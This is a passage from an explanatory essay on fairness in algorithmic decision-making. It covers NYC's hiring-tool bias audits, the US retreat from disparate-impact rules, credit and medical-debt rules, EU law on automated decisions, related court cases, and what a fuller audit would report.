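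Missing data can also hide a gap. In the table above, if all 100 people who didn't give their race were Black, the tool would have selected 110 of 300 Black applicants, and their ratio would be 0.73. When Gerchick and colleagues allowed for missing data in the published audits, they found that the tools could often fail the four-fifths rule.

Researchers spent hundreds of hours looking for audits and found 116. The audits covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report had found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Some employers posted each new audit at the same web address as the last, which erased the old one.

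*Null Compliance* (2024), a study by Wright and colleagues, had students look for audits on employers' websites. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, 267 of the employers had open jobs covered by the city's rules, and the students found audits for 14 of them. The other 253 did not necessarily break the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than anything else, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, and outsiders can't easily check.

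The city's enforcement has been weak too. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller. The responsible city department had looked at 32 companies' audits and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same 32. 75% of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline to report problems with hiring tools never reached the department. The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It can fine employers up to $1,500 per violation per day.

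Better enforcement would produce more impact ratios, but they would still cover only race and sex, and they would not show whether a tool can pick good workers.

### Federal policy on disparate impact

Disparate-impact law includes a test of validity, but it applies only after a worker shows that a practice causes a gap between groups. The employer must then prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the question under civil rights law is whether any screening device measures what the job requires. In practice, an employer that selected people at random would rarely have to answer that question, because random selection would rarely produce a gap.

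The federal government is now retreating from both steps. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. CBS News' *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws with guidelines that pressured employers* reports that in December the Department of Justice effectively ended disparate-impact liability under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers federally funded programmes.

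Credit rules changed next. On 22 April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a rule removing disparate impact from its regulation on equal credit opportunity, effective 21 July, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Fair-housing groups and two firms sued in May but didn't ask for an injunction to stop the rule taking effect. Lenders can still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, according to Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*.

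On 9 June the Department of Justice issued a legal opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to discriminate by race. Its press release, *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, describes a much lighter test for employers, who would need to show only that a practice is reasonable, is useful or helps serve a valid business purpose. The worker would have to prove that the specific practice caused the disparity, and identify an alternative that works equally well for the employer and produces a smaller disparity.

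The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, said the opinion would let businesses "hire based on performance". That is an appeal to noncomparative justice, since it implies that each applicant should get what their own abilities merit. But the opinion also makes it easier for employers to use a test without showing that it measures performance well.

The EEOC plans to repeal the Uniform Guidelines. Its agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, but none had appeared by early December. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the repeal had gone to the White House for review. The law firm Ogletree Deakins points out that the statute would survive the repeal, so workers and state agencies could still bring cases. Employers would lose the standard method of proving that a test is valid. The repeal would remove the government's main guidance on validity, which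 is a noncomparative question, along with its best-known comparative rule.

Illinois and Maryland, by contrast, have passed bills to write disparate-impact liability into state law, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*.

### Limits on data

A law can also forbid decision-makers from holding certain facts against people. Someone who complains that a lender broke such a rule needs to know only what information the lender used in her own case.

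The CFPB tried to do this for medical debt in January 2025, when it issued a rule that would have removed unpaid medical bills from the credit reports of about 15 million people. Trade groups for credit unions and the credit-reporting industry sued, and the bureau, under new leadership, joined them in asking the court to strike down the rule. A federal judge in Texas did so on 11 July 2025. According to the CFPB's archived page, the judge held that the Fair Credit Reporting Act allows lenders to consider medical debts if the entries are coded to conceal the provider and the treatment.

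The statute therefore protects people's privacy about their illnesses, which isn't what most critics of medical debt wanted. A coded entry conceals that a man had cancer, but the debt still counts against him.

More than a dozen states have banned medical debt from credit reports. Lawyers disagree about whether those bans survive the Texas decision. Brownstein's *Federal Court Vacates CFPB’s Medical Debt Rule, Finds FCRA Preempts State Laws* interprets the decision as holding that federal law overrides the bans. The Lown Institute's *CFPB rule to remove medical debt from credit reports blocked in court* argues that the case wasn't about state laws, so the judge's remarks don't invalidate any. The second reading seems right about what the decision did, though other courts may find the judge's reasoning persuasive. Lenders and landlords can ignore medical debt either way, as many large landlords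 already do.

A limit on the use of data, such as criminal records, can depend on a law that compares groups. In 2012 the EEOC advised employers to consider how serious an applicant's crime was, how long ago it happened and whether it mattered for the job, and to let the applicant explain. This advice was about judging each person properly, but its legal basis was that blanket bans exclude more Black and Hispanic applicants. In October 2026 the commission voted to rescind the guidance, as Colvin (2026) reports in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*.

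### Reasons and human review

American lenders that refuse someone credit must give the specific main reasons, and can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. The 2026 credit rule did not change this requirement. Knowing the reasons helps people find errors, such as a loan that belongs to someone else with the same name.

The duty has limits, though. Official guidance lets a lender write "length of residence" without explaining how that counted against the applicant. The reason also only has to be true. The borrower who missed three payments while she was in hospital might receive a letter that correctly cites them, and the lender has no duty to ask why she missed them.

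European Union law gives people more opportunity to respond to decisions about them. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation generally forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the law authorises, or that the person has explicitly agreed to. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to step in, give her point of view and contest the decision.

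The word "solely" could have let a bank avoid the rule by having an employee click "approve" or "reject" after reading a score. The EU's Court of Justice limited this loophole in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

In 2025 the same court ruled on the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a phone contract because of an automated credit assessment. It held that she was entitled to a meaningful explanation of how the assessment used her data, and that a complicated formula wouldn't be enough. An adequate explanation might tell her how different data would have changed the result. That is more useful than "length of residence", but it doesn't show that the data should have counted.

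The EU AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Developers must make these systems appropriately accurate, state how accurate they are, and design them so that a person can oversee and override them. Someone subject to a significant decision can ask whoever made it to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. EU lawmakers have postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses like hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

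Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime using only profiling or personality traits. This addresses a concern close to the objection about being judged by how other people behave. The Act still permits systems that support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime. A tool like COMPAS would probably avoid the ban in many cases because it also uses a defendant's criminal record.

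### "Everyone is treated the same"

Levine and Pannier wrote their account of the two kinds of justice for constitutional courts. They warned against answering a person's claim that a law is unjust to him by saying that the law treats everyone the same. That answer may be true, but he wasn't complaining about a difference in treatment.

*Employment Division v. Smith* (1990) seems to follow this pattern. A drug rehabilitation organisation had fired two men for taking peyote, an illegal drug, at a Native American Church ceremony, and Oregon refused them unemployment benefits. They argued that the state was penalising them for practising their religion. The Supreme Court answered that Oregon's drug law was neutral and applied to everybody.

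A defender of the decision could reply that the Court understood the men but held that the Constitution protects religion only from laws that single it out. If so, the dispute was over whether religious freedom is a comparative or a noncomparative right. Congress treated it as noncomparative in 1993, when it passed a law requiring the government to justify substantial burdens on religion even when they come from general rules.

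Courts sometimes consider whether the use of an algorithm was fair to an individual. A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis after seeing his COMPAS scores, and Loomis argued in 2016 that he had a right to a sentence based on accurate information and on his own case. The state's supreme court rejected both arguments because the judge could weigh the scores against everything else he knew. But it barred judges from treating the scores as decisive and required written warnings about their limits.

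People with noncomparative complaints sometimes have to present them as comparisons because the law offers no other claim. In 2021 a landlord in Massachusetts turned down Mary Louis, a Black woman, because of a score from the screening company SafeRent. She had a housing voucher to help with the rent and references showing 16 years of on-time payments, so she could complain that the score ignored relevant facts about her. The lawsuit argued that such scores disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants with vouchers. SafeRent settled in 2024 for about $2.3 million and agreed not to score applicants with vouchers unless an outside body had validated the score.

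Bias audits make it easier to commit the mistake that Levine and Pannier describe. A rejected applicant might complain to an employer that its software marked her down for a career break she took to look after her father. The employer could reply that an independent auditor found no bias. Early news reports encouraged such replies by describing Local Law 144 as a way to prove that hiring software is free from bias.

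An audit that reports only impact ratios needn't mislead anybody, but it may be the only public evidence about the tool. Local Law 144 also requires employers to tell applicants which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses and how to request an alternative. This would help the applicant with the career break, but the city's rules don't oblige the employer to grant her request.

Narayanan worries more about missing explanations and appeals than about missing audits, because explanations and appeals apply to individual decisions after a system is in use. But an auditor could check both if the law required more than a ratio.

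### What a fuller audit would report

Suppose a benefits agency uses software to look for overpayments among 10,000 people, half in group A and half in group B. It flags 500 people and stops their payments while it investigates. In the end it finds that it had overpaid only 100 of them. A fuller audit might report:

| | Result |
|---|---|
| Group gaps | Of those not overpaid, the software flagged 3% in A and 5% in B |
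| Validity | The agency had overpaid 20% of flagged people, and 1% of a random sample of the rest |
| Relevance of inputs | Frequent changes of address raise the score, but removing them barely affects validity |
| Severity | Wrongly flagged people lost six weeks of payments on average |
| Appeals | Of the 500 people flagged, 120 appealed and 90 won |

Local Law 144 requires something like the first row. The second row shows that the software works, since flagged people are 20 times as likely as others to have been overpaid. It also shows that four in five flags are wrong, which might be acceptable if a flag led only to a phone call.

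The agency withheld 400 × 6 = 2,400 weeks of payments from people who had done nothing to justify it, as the severity row shows. If it kept paying people during investigations, this figure would fall to zero, but the first two rows wouldn't change.

The auditor can measure how much each input adds to validity, but that doesn't settle whether the agency should use it. Leaving out changes of address is an easy decision here because they add almost nothing. It would be harder if they added a lot, since people on low incomes often move because they have to. The agency could at least publish a reason for every input and ask the public about the doubtful ones, as Kiviat's survey did with data used by insurers and lenders.

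Appeals can make a system look better than it is. In this example, 75% of the people who appealed won, but the agency had also wrongly flagged 310 of the 380 who didn't appeal. Those 310 people may have missed the letter or assumed they had no chance. An auditor should re-examine a random sample of unappealed cases.

### Costs and objections

All this would be expensive. The EEOC estimates that employers spend 5.2 million hours and about $273 million a year on much simpler annual reports of their workforce by race and sex. It has proposed abolishing those reports. Local Law 144 audits use the same categories, so New York City might have to maintain its own if the reports are abolished.

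Small organisations also have too little data. An employer that hires ten people a year can't learn much about whether a test predicts performance. The company that sells the test could pool results from many employers, but it would be evaluating its own product unless someone independent had access to the data. Gerchick and colleagues describe another risk, "discrimination-hacking", in which auditors choose data or models that make the results look good. More measures would give auditors more results to choose from, unless the law fixed the method in advance.

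Employers also have a legal reason to keep their findings private. Ogletree Deakins advises them to keep analysing their workforce data, but through lawyers, so that the results stay confidential, which is sensible for a company that might be sued. Lawmakers who wanted candid public audits would probably have to offer some protection to companies that found a problem and fixed it.

The most serious objection is to appeals and human review, because people may use their discretion unfairly. In a 2019 paper, the economist Alex Albright studied a 2011 Kentucky law that required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. The law recommended release without cash bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, but judges could overrule the recommendation. Racial gaps in bail grew after the law took effect.

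Albright found two causes. Judges in whiter counties followed the lenient recommendation more often than judges in racially mixed ones, so white defendants benefited more. Individual judges also overruled the recommendation more often for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white ones. The judges may have known things about the defendants that weren't in her data. Even so, a human reviewer doesn't necessarily make a system fairer.

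An audit of the software alone would miss racial disparities in how judges override its recommendations. Suppose a tool recommends release for 100 Black and 100 white defendants, but judges impose cash bail on 30 of the Black defendants and 20 of the white ones. The impact ratio is 1 for the recommendations and 70/80, or 0.875, for the judges' decisions, which would still pass the four-fifths rule. An auditor would have to compare override rates to notice that judges overrode the tool one and a half times as often for Black defendants, and then read the files to find out whether the judges had good reasons.
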